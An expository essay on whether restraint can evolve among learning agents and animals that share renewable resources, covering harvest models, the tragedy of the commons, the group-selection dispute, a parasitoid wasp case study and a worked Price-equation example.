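# Can restraint evolve in populations of learning agents that share resources?

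## Shared resources, restraint and how populations adapt

A fish stock, a pasture or a forest can replace only a limited amount of what its users take. If together they take more than that, the resource shrinks and may eventually disappear. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have all asked when competing users will take little enough for the resource to last. They study users ranging from grazing animals and fishing fleets to computer programs that learn by trial and error, but the problem has much the same structure in each case.

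Economists use the term common-pool resource for something that many users can draw on, that is hard to close off, and that leaves less for others whenever one user takes some. Ostrom (2009), in her Nobel lecture *Beyond Markets and States*, sorted goods by how much one person's use subtracts from what is left and by how hard it is to keep people out. Food and clothing run out with use, but a seller can easily withhold them. National defence is hard to withhold, but one citizen's safety does not use up another's. Fisheries, forests and groundwater run out with use and are also hard to fence off. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, also distinguish the stock of a resource that regrows (the fish in the lake) from its flow (the new fish each year), which may shrink when the stock does.

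### How much a stock can yield

The usual model of regrowth is the logistic curve, which dates from the 1830s. Let x be the size of the stock, K the carrying capacity (the size at which an unharvested stock stops growing) and r the rate at which a very small stock grows. In one time step the stock adds

G(x) = r · x · (1 − x/K)

Growth is slow when there are few individuals to breed and when the stock is crowded near its carrying capacity, K. It peaks at x = K/2, where it equals rK/4. Fisheries scientists call this peak the maximum sustainable yield. *Maximum Sustainable Yield* (Tsikliras and Froese, 2019) defines it as the highest catch that a stock can keep supplying under average environmental conditions. The logistic curve places the peak at K/2, but a rival model described in the same paper places it at 37% of carrying capacity.

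A lake with K = 100 and r = 0.5 regrows 12.5 units a step at a stock of 50, which is 1.25 for each of ten users. If one user doubles its take, it immediately gains 1.25 units a step, and the total harvest rises to 13.75. Regrowth can never exceed 12.5, so the stock loses at least 1.25 units every step and must eventually collapse if nobody cuts back. The decline speeds up because regrowth shrinks as the stock falls further below 50. The lake holds about 35 units after ten steps, and on the eighteenth it can no longer supply the harvest.

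Fixing the catch at the maximum sustainable yield is risky even if no user is greedy. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a lecture that uses the same model, describes it as a knife-edge. A stock that starts above K/2 settles back to K/2, but if one bad year pushes it below that level, the catch exceeds regrowth and the stock falls to zero. Several fisheries collapsed under management based on the maximum sustainable yield, including the Atlantic cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992. Catching a fixed share of the stock is much safer because the catch also shrinks after a bad year.

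Harvesting by shares also changes how greed affects the lake. Suppose each of the ten users takes 2.5% of the stock per step. The stock settles at 50 and everyone gets 1.25, as before. If one user goes up to 5%, the stock settles at 45 instead of collapsing. The greedy user gets 2.25 per step indefinitely, and the other nine get 1.125 each. If all ten go up to 5%, they remove half the stock each step, and it dwindles to nothing because regrowth cannot replace that much at any stock size.

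### Why an owner holds back and a crowd does not

In a tragedy of the commons, users exhaust a shared resource because each gains from taking more, while the loss is spread over all of them. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), where he imagined herdsmen on an open pasture. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from the extra grazing. So he adds the animal, then another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way. The same incentive exists at the lake, where the user who moves to 5% gains 1.00 a step and the other nine lose 1.125 between them, or 0.125 each.

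Economists had reached this conclusion earlier by studying fisheries. In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island and found that the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially while landings had not risen in years (recounted in Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2023, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). Gordon argued that a newcomer compares the average catch with his own costs and ignores how much his arrival lowers everybody else's catch. Boats therefore keep joining until average earnings only just cover costs. By then the fishery's potential profit is gone, even if plenty of fish remain.

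Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, argues that the tragedy occurs because nobody has the right to keep others out, and that as few as two competing fishers are enough to cause it. Karpoff thinks Hardin was wrong to blame freedom and population growth in a finite world. On Karpoff's account, who bears the consequences of a harvest matters much more than how many users there are.

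A sole owner bears all the later losses from overfishing. An owner who takes 13.75 from the lake instead of 12.5 gains 1.25 today, but every later shortfall comes out of the owner's own catch. If fishing costs money, the most profitable catch is below the maximum sustainable one, since the last few fish cost more to land than they are worth. A patient owner therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, but ownership doesn't guarantee restraint. A fish left in a nearly empty lake turns into at most 1.5 fish by the next step, so an owner who values a fish next step at less than two thirds of a fish today does best to empty the lake and leave. Perolat and colleagues found that a learning program with a small map to itself learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably.

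The reasoning fails under open access, because the user who spares a fish is usually not the one who catches it later. Karpoff found an early statement of this in a 1919 report by two US government biologists on salmon canning in Alaska. They wrote that whatever a canner spares for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans."

In the ten-user lake with fixed takes, a user can end up with much less by holding back alone. Suppose one user has already doubled its take and a second is deciding whether to do the same. If the second user keeps taking 1.25 units per step, the lake supplies everyone in full for 17 steps, and the second user collects about 21 units before the end. If it doubles its take too, the lake supplies everyone in full for only 11 steps, but the second user collects 27.5 units. Its restraint would give the others six more full steps but leave it with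 less. This result doesn't depend on impatience, because every unit counts the same whenever it arrives.

People sometimes escape the tragedy of the commons. Ostrom reports that anonymous participants in laboratory experiments overharvest when they are isolated from one another, and that letting them talk reduces overharvesting and raises their joint earnings. Hardin's argument applies when each user decides alone and nothing coordinates their decisions.

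### Restraint and its look-alikes

A full lake is not enough to show that its users are restrained. Restraint, in the sense that makes it an evolutionary puzzle, means that an agent harvests or reproduces more slowly than it could, and so does worse than greedier rivals but helps the resource last. The nine users who each take 2.5% while the tenth takes 5% are restrained in this sense, because they keep the lake going and each get half as much as the tenth.

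A patient owner with no rivals takes as little as a restrained user of a shared resource, but does so out of prudence, since taking more would leave the owner worse off by the owner's own reckoning. Prudence and restraint are easy to confuse. *Conservation by native peoples* (1994), a study of subsistence hunters, counts a behaviour as conservation when the harvester accepts a short-term loss in exchange for sustainable harvests later. This is stricter than calling any light use of nature conservation, but a prudent owner would still meet the definition. It doesn't specify who collects the later harvests.

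Use can also be low because the users are few or weak. Hardin thought an open pasture might work reasonably well for centuries, even with no herdsman holding back, so long as war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and cattle far below what the land could carry. Perolat and colleagues found something similar in their apple-harvesting game, where agents learned to knock one another out of play for 25 steps at a time, and the apples lasted because fewer agents were picking them.

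These cases differ in what would happen to one agent that took more while the rest carried on as before. If it would do better than its neighbours and better than it does now, the others are giving up gains by holding back. If it would end up worse off, they are merely prudent. If it cannot take more, the sustainable outcome depends on that limit and will probably end if the agent becomes more capable.

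### Selection, learning and imitation

A population can change without any of its members working this out. Under natural selection, individuals inherit traits such as a harvest rate, and those that do well leave more offspring. Suppose a tenth of a large population takes the double share, and everyone breeds in proportion to what they harvest. The greedy type harvests twice as much as the other type whatever the size of the stock, so it leaves twice as many offspring per head in each generation. Its share of the population rises from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. The falling stock hurts both types in the same proportion, so it doesn't slow the greedy type's spread.

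Reinforcement learning works within a lifetime. The learner has a policy, which is the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions, and after each action it receives a reward, a number such as 1 for every unit harvested. By trial and error it shifts its policy towards the actions that bring more reward. Most learners also have a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. The learner tries to maximise the expected value of

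r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Perolat and colleagues gave each agent this goal with its own rewards in the sum and nobody else's. Researchers call such agents independent learners: each treats the others as part of the environment.

In the lake with fixed takes, if the other nine hold back whatever happens, an independent learner that doubles its take gets 2.5 a step for 17 steps and then practically nothing, while one that holds back gets 1.25 a step indefinitely. Doubling gives the larger discounted sum when γ is below about 0.96. Above that, holding back gives the larger sum and is a matter of prudence, but only as long as the other nine hold back too, and they are learners who will at some point try taking more. Even a patient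 learner may not connect taking an extra unit with its penalty, because the reward arrives at once and the penalty arrives many steps later, mixed with the effects of what the nine others did in the meantime.

Imitation is the remaining route. In payoff-biased imitation an agent looks at a peer and copies the peer's strategy with a probability that rises with how much better the peer has done. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use a common form of the rule in their simulations. Agent i, with payoff Pᵢ, copies agent k, with payoff Pₖ, with probability

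1 / (1 + exp(−δ·(Pₖ − Pᵢ)))

When two users meet, δ sets how strongly their payoffs affect the chance that one copies the other's strategy. If both have earned the same, the chance is one half. With δ = 1, a user with a payoff of 1.125 copies the greedy user, who has 2.25, about 75% of the time, and the greedy user copies the other about 25% of the time. Strategies that earn more therefore spread. With small random copying errors to supply new variants, the process can behave very much like natural selection, as Gupta and colleagues point out. It is much faster because it doesn't require births or deaths.

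These processes can also run one inside another. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, built a system with two loops. In the fast inner loop, agents play a resource game repeatedly and learn a policy by reinforcement. Their reward combines the apples they collect with a built-in motive, an extra term that depends on how well they and the other players are doing. This motive stays fixed during the inner loop and evolves in the slow outer loop, where the system copies high-scoring motives with small random changes and drops low-scoring ones.

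### Where success is scored

The designer of such a system has to choose how to score a motive, and Wang and colleagues tried two ways. In one version, a motive's score was the return of the individual agent that carried it. In the other, all the players in a game shared a motive, and its score was the return of the whole group. Selection could therefore favor either successful agents or successful groups without any change to the games or the learning method.

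Nature has no such switch, but the same two quantities are present. Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, splits the success of an individual that lives in a group into what it gains by outcompeting its neighbours and how productive the group is. In the lake where one user takes 5%, that user gets the most of the ten, but the lake's total yield falls from 12.5 to 12.375 a step, and falls much further as more users do the same. Restraint disappears if agents breed, learn or copy according to how they rank within their own lake, but it may survive if whole lakes grow, fail or serve as models for others according to how much they produce. Usually both processes happen at once, and the Price equation, a mathematical identity, can separate their effects.

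Whether restraint lasts in a population that shares a resource, living or artificial, depends on the level at which success is scored, and on whether scoring between groups outweighs scoring within them often enough. Biologists have argued over this since the 1960s, when the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own numbers for the good of the group.

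## The dispute over restraint for the good of the group

In the 1930s Vero Wynne-Edwards, a British zoologist, joined an expedition to northern Labrador and noticed that some fulmars were old enough to breed but did not. He interpreted this as a form of population control, as Egerton (2015) recounts in *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55*. He developed the idea in his book *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), where he argued that much of animal social life serves to keep numbers below the level at which a population would damage its own food supply.

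Many ecologists already believed something like this. Ricklefs (2000), in *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*, quotes a widely read 1949 textbook that explained the balance between births and deaths by the "natural selection of population units." Wynne-Edwards acknowledged more fully than most of them what this belief required. An animal that gives up breeding leaves no offspring, so selection among individuals cannot spread the habit. He concluded that only selection between groups could produce it.

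### Competing for territory instead of food

The theory starts from the same problem as the shared lake. Food sets the final limit on how many animals a place can support, but animals that compete directly for food will strip it before hunger stops them. Wynne-Edwards proposed that they compete instead for things such as territory or high rank. A moor or a cliff has room for only so many territories, and animals without one do not breed, so the contest caps the breeding population while there is still plenty to eat.

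To set the cap at the right level, the animals also need a way to gauge how crowded they are. Wynne-Edwards thought they did this through mass displays, such as the evening flights of starlings over a roost, which he called epideictic displays. Nobody has clearly shown that animals use these displays to adjust their breeding. He argued that groups with such customs survived and spread, while groups without them exhausted their food and died out. He presented the idea to general readers in 1964 in *Population Control in Animals*, an article in Scientific American.

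The red grouse, a game bird of the British moors, became his main case. Some birds hold territories, and he called the rest outcasts. According to West-Eberhard's (1986) review of his second book, *Evolution Through Group Selection*, he believed that the outcasts give in and die when they could have gone on eating, so the food passes intact through the territory holders to the next generation. Grouse tend to breed near where they hatched, so the birds that inherit the food are largely the group's own descendants.

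It is hard to tell from this whether the outcasts are restrained. An outcast gives something up by yielding if it could leave more young by ignoring the territorial rules. If the owners would drive it off again, it gives up nothing. Both kinds of outcast would look much the same to somebody watching the moor.

Later work also weakened the link between territories and grouse numbers. Grouse in North Yorkshire went through cycles of growth and collapse that territory spacing did not seem to explain. The parasitologist Peter Hudson suspected that parasites were the cause. According to Egerton, Hudson invented a medicated grit that rid the birds of their parasites, and the cycles disappeared. Territories might still hold down the average number of grouse, but something other than social behaviour was driving the largest swings on those moors. Red grouse have remained a standard test case, and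 *Insights into population ecology from long-term studies of red grouse* (Martinez-Padilla, Redpath and colleagues, 2014) traces work on them back to the 1950s.

In *Territorial Behavior and Population Regulation in Birds*, Brown distinguishes two claims made by Wynne-Edwards. The first is that territorial behaviour limits the number of birds, and the second is that it evolved because it has this effect. Some of Wynne-Edwards's critics accepted the first claim but rejected the second.

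### Why a bird might lay fewer eggs

David Lack, an ornithologist at Oxford, had been arguing against a version of the second claim since the 1940s. The dispute then was about clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays at one time. Alexander Skutch, who had spent years watching tropical birds, thought they laid small clutches because adults lived long and few young were needed to replace them. In a full population, Skutch wrote, extra fecundity "is of no advantage to any individual", since it doesn't help a bird find food or escape its enemies.

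Lack answered that this leaves out inheritance. If daughters lay clutches about as large as their mothers' and nothing else differs, the offspring of birds that raise more young will make up more of the next generation, whether or not the population needs them. In a 1949 reply that Ricklefs quotes, Lack held that tropical birds raise as many young as they can, regardless of how many would be enough to replace the dead.

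Lack's rule was that the normal clutch is the one that produces the most young surviving to become parents, which can be fewer eggs than the birds are able to lay. Suppose parents that lay five eggs raise 2.6 young to breeding age on average, while parents that lay seven divide the same food among more chicks and raise only 2.1. The five-egg birds look restrained, but their type spreads because it leaves more descendants.

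Lack also explained how numbers could stay steady without self-control. Deaths from hunger and other causes take a larger share of a population as it becomes denser. Birds can therefore breed as fast as their food allows, and the surplus dies. He pointed to the grey heron, whose numbers recovered quickly after a severe winter while it laid clutches of normal size. If a normal clutch is enough for rapid growth in a sparse population, in ordinary years it must produce more young than can survive.

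Ricklefs thinks Lack won the main point but took too narrow a view of it, treating food for the nestlings as almost the only thing that mattered. Reginald Moreau had suggested in 1944 that a brood of five might wear the parents out, so that over a lifetime they would raise fewer young than parents with smaller broods. A noisy, crowded nest might also attract more predators. By the late 1960s most biologists had moved to this broader view, in which selection favours the best use of time and effort over a whole life. This further weakened Wynne-Edwards's case, because a bird that lays fewer eggs than the number of young it could feed may still be raising as many of its own young as it can over its lifetime.

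Lack replied directly to Wynne-Edwards in 1966, in an appendix to his *Population Studies of Birds*, which drew on about a dozen long-term studies. A review of the book in the journal *Oryx* cast Lack as the defender of "the Darwinian citadel."

### A benefit to the group is not enough

George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, argued more generally the same year in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* that a trait can help a group without having evolved for that purpose. If every deer in a herd is fast because fast deer escape wolves, the herd is fast too and may outlast a slower herd, but its speed still evolved through selection on individual deer. To show that a trait is a group adaptation, a biologist has to show that selection between groups shaped it, not just that it benefits the group.

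Williams added a rule for cases that both kinds of selection could explain. As West-Eberhard summarises it, biologists should prefer the explanation at the lower level, that of genes or individuals. Group selection could still occur, but anyone who favoured it as an explanation now had the burden of providing evidence that the simpler account fails.

In *Nature* in 1964, John Maynard Smith questioned whether the mechanism could work at all. According to Egerton, he granted that territories limit the number of nesting pairs but thought individual selection was enough to explain them. A bird with a territory secures food and a nest site for its own chicks, while one that has lost a contest may do better to wait for a vacancy than to risk injury in another fight.

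Traits that do reduce an individual's own number of offspring are vulnerable to invasion by individuals without them. Suppose one greedy animal joins a group of 1,000 that all hold back. If the greedy type leaves twice as many offspring as the others, as it did in the lake, it makes up about half of the group after ten generations. The group may be heading for collapse by then, but the collapse comes too late to save restraint there, and greedy migrants have already had ten generations to reach neighbouring groups.

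Selection between groups can maintain restraint only if greedy groups fail quickly, before they pass the trait on, and purely restrained groups keep forming to replace them. Maynard Smith built a small model of mice living in haystacks to see when this would happen and found that the conditions were narrow. Wynne-Edwards replied that a field naturalist and a laboratory zoologist were bound to have trouble agreeing. Egerton calls this a mischaracterisation, since Maynard Smith was a theoretician. The reply also did not solve the problem of greedy migrants.

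### What Wynne-Edwards gave up and what he kept

By 1978 Wynne-Edwards was prepared to accept the theorists' conclusion that group selection works too slowly to overtake the spread of selfish genes, but he then changed his mind. His 1986 book *Evolution Through Group Selection* restated the theory and drew on twenty years of grouse research to support it.

In passages of the new book that West-Eberhard quotes, Wynne-Edwards admitted that in the old one he had been "unable to suggest" how the welfare of a group could come before the self-interest of its members, or how cooperators could match the success of freeloaders. He wrote that this was why most evolutionists had rejected the idea. He now thought the answer was that cooperators leave their descendants a productive food supply as well as their genes, while freeloaders leave theirs a depleted one.

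West-Eberhard, a biologist who studied social insects, found this exasperating, because the answer was very close to one that William Hamilton had published in 1964. Hamilton reasoned that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. The number of offspring the helper gives up must be smaller than the number the relative gains multiplied by the chance that they share the gene by descent. For a full sibling that chance is one half, so the gene can spread if the helper gives up one offspring and the sibling gains more than two. Biologists call this kin selection. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* notes that Maynard Smith coined the term in his 1964 criticism of Wynne-Edwards to distinguish the process from group selection.

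Grouse that breed near where they hatched will have relatives as neighbours. If an outcast's death leaves more food for its cousins, kin selection might favour it. Wynne-Edwards rejected this reading. He held that the predictions of kin selection came true only under the conditions for group selection. West-Eberhard replied that one could equally say the predictions of group selection came true only under the conditions for kin selection. She also complained that his book did not cite Williams's 1966 critique.

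West-Eberhard's own proposal for the grouse allowed for both individual and group selection. Individual selection could have established territories, because a bird that defends a good patch feeds and protects itself better. If territories then also kept populations from dying out, selection between populations might have helped to preserve them. Wynne-Edwards insisted that the benefit to the group was the only possible explanation. Biologists had largely stopped treating the question as a choice between the two, and West-Eberhard quotes Maynard Smith's 1976 remark that "the argument is quantitative, not qualitative."

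### Groups that form and re-mix

A 1975 paper by David Sloan Wilson, a young American biologist, had encouraged Wynne-Edwards to try again. Wilson dropped the assumption that groups must stay apart for generations and compete through extinction. Many animals spend only part of their lives in small groups. Some insect larvae, for example, hatch in separate puddles and affect one another's chances of surviving and reproducing while they are there. As adults, they fly off and mate across a wide area before new groups form.

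In such a population, greedy larvae outcompete restrained ones in every puddle that holds both. But a puddle with many restrained larvae keeps its food for longer and may send out more adults. If the puddles differ enough in their make-up, the restrained type's share can shrink within every mixed puddle and still grow in the population as a whole. This doesn't require any group to go extinct, but it does require the re-mixing, which breaks up each group before the greedy type takes it over.

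This removed part of Maynard Smith's objection, but it required groups to keep forming with different proportions of restrained members. The most obvious way for that to happen is for relatives to end up in the same group, so critics could say that Wilson had rediscovered kin selection. In many models, the two accounts do give the same result.

Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober took up the question of what counts as group selection in 1994, and again in their book *Unto Others* (1998). They noticed that a biologist can average the number of offspring of restrained animals across all the groups, find that it is higher than the average for greedy animals, and call the result individual selection. Sober and Wilson considered this a mistake, because the average is higher only because some groups did better than others, and averaging hides that. Their point also bears on Williams's rule.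 If individual selection is defined as favoring whichever type has the most offspring on average, then an individual-level explanation is always available, and preferring it does not help identify the causes.

Edward O. Wilson (no relation), the Harvard biologist whose *Sociobiology* (1975) had made kin selection famous, gradually came to share this view. In their 2007 paper *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, the two Wilsons described their field as being in "theoretical disarray" and blamed this partly on a reluctance to revisit the rejection of group selection in the 1960s.

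### The exchange of 2010 and what remains in dispute

The dispute became public in 2010, when the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita published a *Nature* paper with Edward Wilson on insects with sterile workers. They argued that Hamilton's method of counting effects on relatives holds only under restrictive assumptions, and that ordinary models of natural selection could do everything it did if they included the structure of the population. They saw close relatedness as more a consequence of colony life than its cause.

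In the reply, published in *Nature* the following year, 137 signatories wrote that the argument rested on "a misunderstanding of evolutionary theory and a misrepresentation of the empirical literature." They said Hamilton's theory was as general as natural selection and had a long record of successful predictions, such as the ratio of males to females that insect colonies raise. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson maintained their position.

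The record of predictions is a strong point in the reply's favour, because the 2010 paper offered much less evidence of that kind. The number of people who signed the reply doesn't settle the mathematical question. Neither side was defending Wynne-Edwards. The exchange was about ants, bees and termites, most of which live in families, and workers raising their own sisters are a very different case from grouse on a moor restraining themselves for one another's sake.

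Biologists on both sides now accept that selection can act at more than one level, and that a trait that reduces its carrier's reproduction can evolve only if its benefits go mostly to others who carry it. Hardly anyone still assumes that animals will limit themselves for the good of their species. Even the Wilsons, who defended group selection, called the 1962 version naive.

Supporters of multilevel selection and kin selection still disagree about which way of describing selection is better. Supporters of multilevel selection say that dividing selection into competition within and between groups shows what is causing the change. Supporters of kin selection say that their version is easier to apply and test, and most biologists who study behaviour use it. The two sides also disagree about the facts, because nobody has settled how often selection between groups is strong enough to matter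 in nature, especially where group members are not close relatives.

### A wasp that leaves most of its hosts

The critics' demand that simpler explanations come first is easier to judge in a case where researchers have worked through those explanations. The wasp *Hyposoter horticola* is a parasitoid, meaning that its young grow inside another insect and kill it. In the Åland islands of Finland, it lives entirely off one butterfly, the Glanville fritillary. Females find nearly all the butterfly's egg clusters, and several may watch the same cluster for weeks until it is ready. One then spends 20 to 60 minutes laying her eggs in about a third of the 150 or so in the cluster. Before leaving, she marks the surrounding leaves with a chemical that deters other wasps.

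In *The puzzle of partial resource use by a parasitoid wasp*, Montovan, Couchoux and colleagues (2014) set out to explain why a wasp that is short of hosts leaves two thirds of them alone. The wasps seem to obey a signal to do so, which makes their behavior look like an excellent example of the restraint for the good of the group that Wynne-Edwards proposed.

They first found that the wasp could parasitise more eggs than it does. A female carries about 550 mature eggs, enough for several whole clusters. Wasps in the laboratory reached the inner eggs of a cluster as often as the outer ones. The host eggs stayed vulnerable for at least about 28 hours, far longer than any wasp's visit. Butterflies from Morocco, where this wasp does not occur, were no easier to parasitise than those from Åland, which suggests that the local hosts have not evolved a defence.

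Another possible explanation is that the wasps spare hosts for the future. Ecologists call this prudent predation, a slightly confusing name because it refers to restraint that leaves an individual with fewer offspring, not to the self-interest of a sole owner. Montovan and colleagues rejected this explanation without an experiment, based on how the wasps live. Sparing hosts leaves more butterflies the next year, but a wasp that holds back benefits only if her own descendants find them. That requires small populations with little mixing. The butterfly does live in scattered local populations, occupying 300 to 500 of about 4,000 small meadows in any year, but the wasps range across many meadows and differ very little genetically from one part of the islands to another. A greedier female would have all the extra offspring herself, while every wasp in Åland would share the resulting loss of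 hosts.

The argument from the wasps' mixing is strong, because mixing removes the group differences that group selection would need. It depends on how the population is arranged today, though, and nobody measured what happens to a wasp that takes more than a third. Montovan and colleagues conclude that individual selection is the stronger force, but they infer this from the wasps' mixing rather than from a direct comparison of the two forces.

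Another possibility was that young wasps develop better in caterpillar nests with few parasites, since the caterpillars feed and shelter together. The researchers raised nests in which between 5% and 65% of the caterpillars carried wasps. The young wasps did about equally well throughout that range.

The explanation that survived is that a wasp does best for herself by leaving early. She probes the eggs haphazardly, and only one larva can grow in each host. If she makes b probes a minute in a cluster of N eggs, the share she has parasitised after t minutes is roughly

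1 − e^(−bt/N)

With 150 eggs and one probe a minute, she has used 31% of the eggs after about 56 minutes, so nearly a third of her probes now land on eggs she has already used. She recognises these and avoids laying in them again 77% of the time, but the probes are still wasted. Eventually she gains more by moving to a fresh cluster, and how soon depends on how much time she loses by switching.

Montovan and colleagues found that the best share is close to the observed 30% if each new cluster takes the wasp about half an hour. The fit is rough. With the round numbers above, the simplest version of the model predicts that she will stop at about 44%, or a little under 40% if every host that receives two eggs is lost. Half an hour also seems too long, because the wasps already know where the clusters are and most trips between them take seconds or minutes. On the other hand, a successful mother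 parasitises only about four clusters in her life. The researchers suggest that the half hour should include time spent guarding and competing for future clusters, which is plausible, but they did not measure that time.

A second wasp species attacks the young of the first, especially in heavily parasitised nests. The fitted risk to each young wasp rises from about 17% when a tenth of the caterpillars carry wasps to about 44% when six tenths do. Adding this risk to the model lowers the share of each cluster at which a female should stop. If the risk had shaped the wasps' behaviour, females from Estonia, where the second species is absent, should use more of each cluster. Montovan and colleagues offered clusters to wasps from both places and found no significant difference. This counts against the explanation, though with only 10 to 14 clusters for each pairing of wasp and host, they could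 have missed a modest difference.

Leaving early also accounts for the chemical mark, which none of the other explanations does. The mark can keep a female from wasting time on a cluster she has already used. A second female who finds it usually does better to look for a fresh cluster, so she gains by heeding it. On this account neither wasp gives anything up for the sake of the others.​

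## The arithmetic of selection within and between groups

If the argument over group selection is quantitative, as Maynard Smith said, biologists need a way to measure selection within groups and selection between groups on one scale. Most of them use an equation that George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972. It gives the size of the change due to each kind of selection, so it can show how a trait becomes less common in every group but more common overall.

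### Two groups of ten

Suppose a population consists of two groups of ten agents, and each group lives off its own patch of a renewable resource. The first group has eight restrained agents and two greedy ones, and the second has two restrained agents and eight greedy ones. Restraint keeps a patch productive, so everyone in a group does better when more of its agents are restrained. If p is the fraction of a group that is restrained, a restrained agent leaves 1 + 2p offspring on average, and a greedy agent leaves 0.5 more. Offspring are restrained or greedy like their parents.

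| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained share before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| Offspring per restrained agent | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.36 |
| Offspring per greedy agent | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.14 |
| Total offspring | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Restrained share after | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.524 |

In both groups, the greedy agents leave more offspring on average than the restrained ones. Across the whole population, however, the restrained agents leave more, because most of them live in the productive group and most of the greedy agents live in the poor one. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

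The restrained agents here give up offspring. If one of the eight in the first group turned greedy, p would fall to 0.7, and that agent would leave 2.9 offspring instead of 2.6.

### The Price equation

Number the parents and let qᵢ be the share of the population that parent i makes up. Let zᵢ be its trait, here 1 for a restrained agent and 0 for a greedy one. Its fitness, wᵢ, is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so the average of w is 1. Its offspring have the trait value zᵢ + Δzᵢ and make up a share qᵢwᵢ of the next generation. The average trait therefore changes by

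Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Collecting the terms that contain Δzᵢ gives

Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − z̄) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Because the average of w is 1, the bracket is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. That is the definition of a covariance, so

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

where E means the average over all parents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, describes the first term as selection and the second as transmission. Selection raises restraint if restrained agents tend to leave more offspring. Transmission covers any systematic difference between parents and offspring, such as mutation or copying errors, and in the example it is zero.

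The derivation never required i to be an individual. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, uses this to expand the equation into levels. Treat each group j as a parent with average fitness Wⱼ and average trait Zⱼ. The change inside a group then takes the place of transmission, and the same equation applies to it. If offspring match their parents, the result is

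Δz̄ = Cov(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) + E[Covⱼ(w, z)]

The first term is selection between groups, and the second is the average of selection within them.

The average agent in the example leaves 2.25 offspring. Members of the first group average 2.7 and members of the second average 1.8, so their relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8. The first group is 0.2 above the average in relative fitness and 0.3 above it in restraint, and the second is below by the same amounts. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.06 for each group, so the between-group term is +0.060.

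The restrained share falls by 0.030 within the first group and by 0.044 within the second. These changes are weighted by 1.2 and 0.8, because the first group produces more of the next generation. Each weighted change is about −0.036, so their average, the within-group term, is also about −0.036. Adding the between-group term of +0.060 gives +0.024, the rise in the overall restrained share from 0.500 to 0.524.

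Some theorists regard the equation as empty because it follows from definitions alone. Gardner recounts that the mathematical biologist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. Frank points out that the equation gives the average trait in the next generation but not the covariance there, which is needed to calculate the generation after that. To predict what happens to restraint over many generations, a theorist has to make assumptions about how groups form, mix and die.

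### How different the groups must be

In the example, a group's average number of offspring is 1.5 + 1.5p. Write V_B for the variance in the restrained share between groups and V_W for the average variance within them. The between-group term is then 1.5·V_B and the within-group term is −0.5·V_W, each divided by the overall average of 2.25. If F is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, restraint spreads when

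1.5·F > 0.5·(1 − F)

which simplifies to 2F > 0.5, or F > 0.25. The total variance in the example is 0.25, of which 0.09 lies between the groups. That makes F = 0.36, comfortably above the threshold.

The condition 2F > 0.5 is Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, r·b > c, with benefit b = 2, cost c = 0.5 and relatedness r = F. Hamilton first measured r by common descent. In 1970 he rebuilt his theory on Price's equation, and r became a statistical measure of how well an agent's own type predicts the types of those who affect it.

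In the two groups, a restrained agent belongs on average to a group that is 68% restrained, and a greedy agent to one that is 32% restrained. The difference, 0.36, equals F. Frank stresses that selection depends on this association and not on what causes it. Birch and Okasha (2015) make the same point about genes but add that common ancestry is the usual cause in practice.

### Why four is the break-even size

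The two groups differ much more than randomly formed groups usually would. When groups of n agents form at random from a large population, F is about 1/n, because the average of n independent draws has 1/n of the variance of a single draw. For groups of ten, F is about 0.1, well below 0.25, and restraint would fall from one half to about 0.467 in a single generation.

When groups form at random, Hamilton's rule becomes 2/n > 0.5, where n is group size. Restraint spreads in groups of fewer than four, declines in larger groups, and does neither when n = 4.

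In groups smaller than four, an agent leaves more offspring if it holds back. A restrained agent in a group of n raises the fitness of every member, including itself, by 2/n. In a group of three, it gives up 0.5 and gets back 0.67. Two restrained partners in a pair leave 3 offspring each. If one of them turns greedy, it leaves 2.5, which is more than its partner's 2 but fewer than the 3 it left before.

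Biologists distinguish *weak altruism*, which leaves its carrier worse off only relative to its group-mates, from *strong altruism*, which also reduces the carrier's own number of offspring. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* explains that weak altruism can spread in randomly formed groups, but strong altruism needs positive assortment, meaning that altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance. Judged by what an agent would gain by taking more, restraint in a pair is self-interested. But in a group of ten it is a sacrifice, since the agent loses 0.3 overall while the other nine gain 1.8 between them. Restraint can spread there only if the agent's relatedness to the other nine, not counting itself, is above 0.3/1.8, or one sixth. In the two-group example, this relatedness is 0.29.

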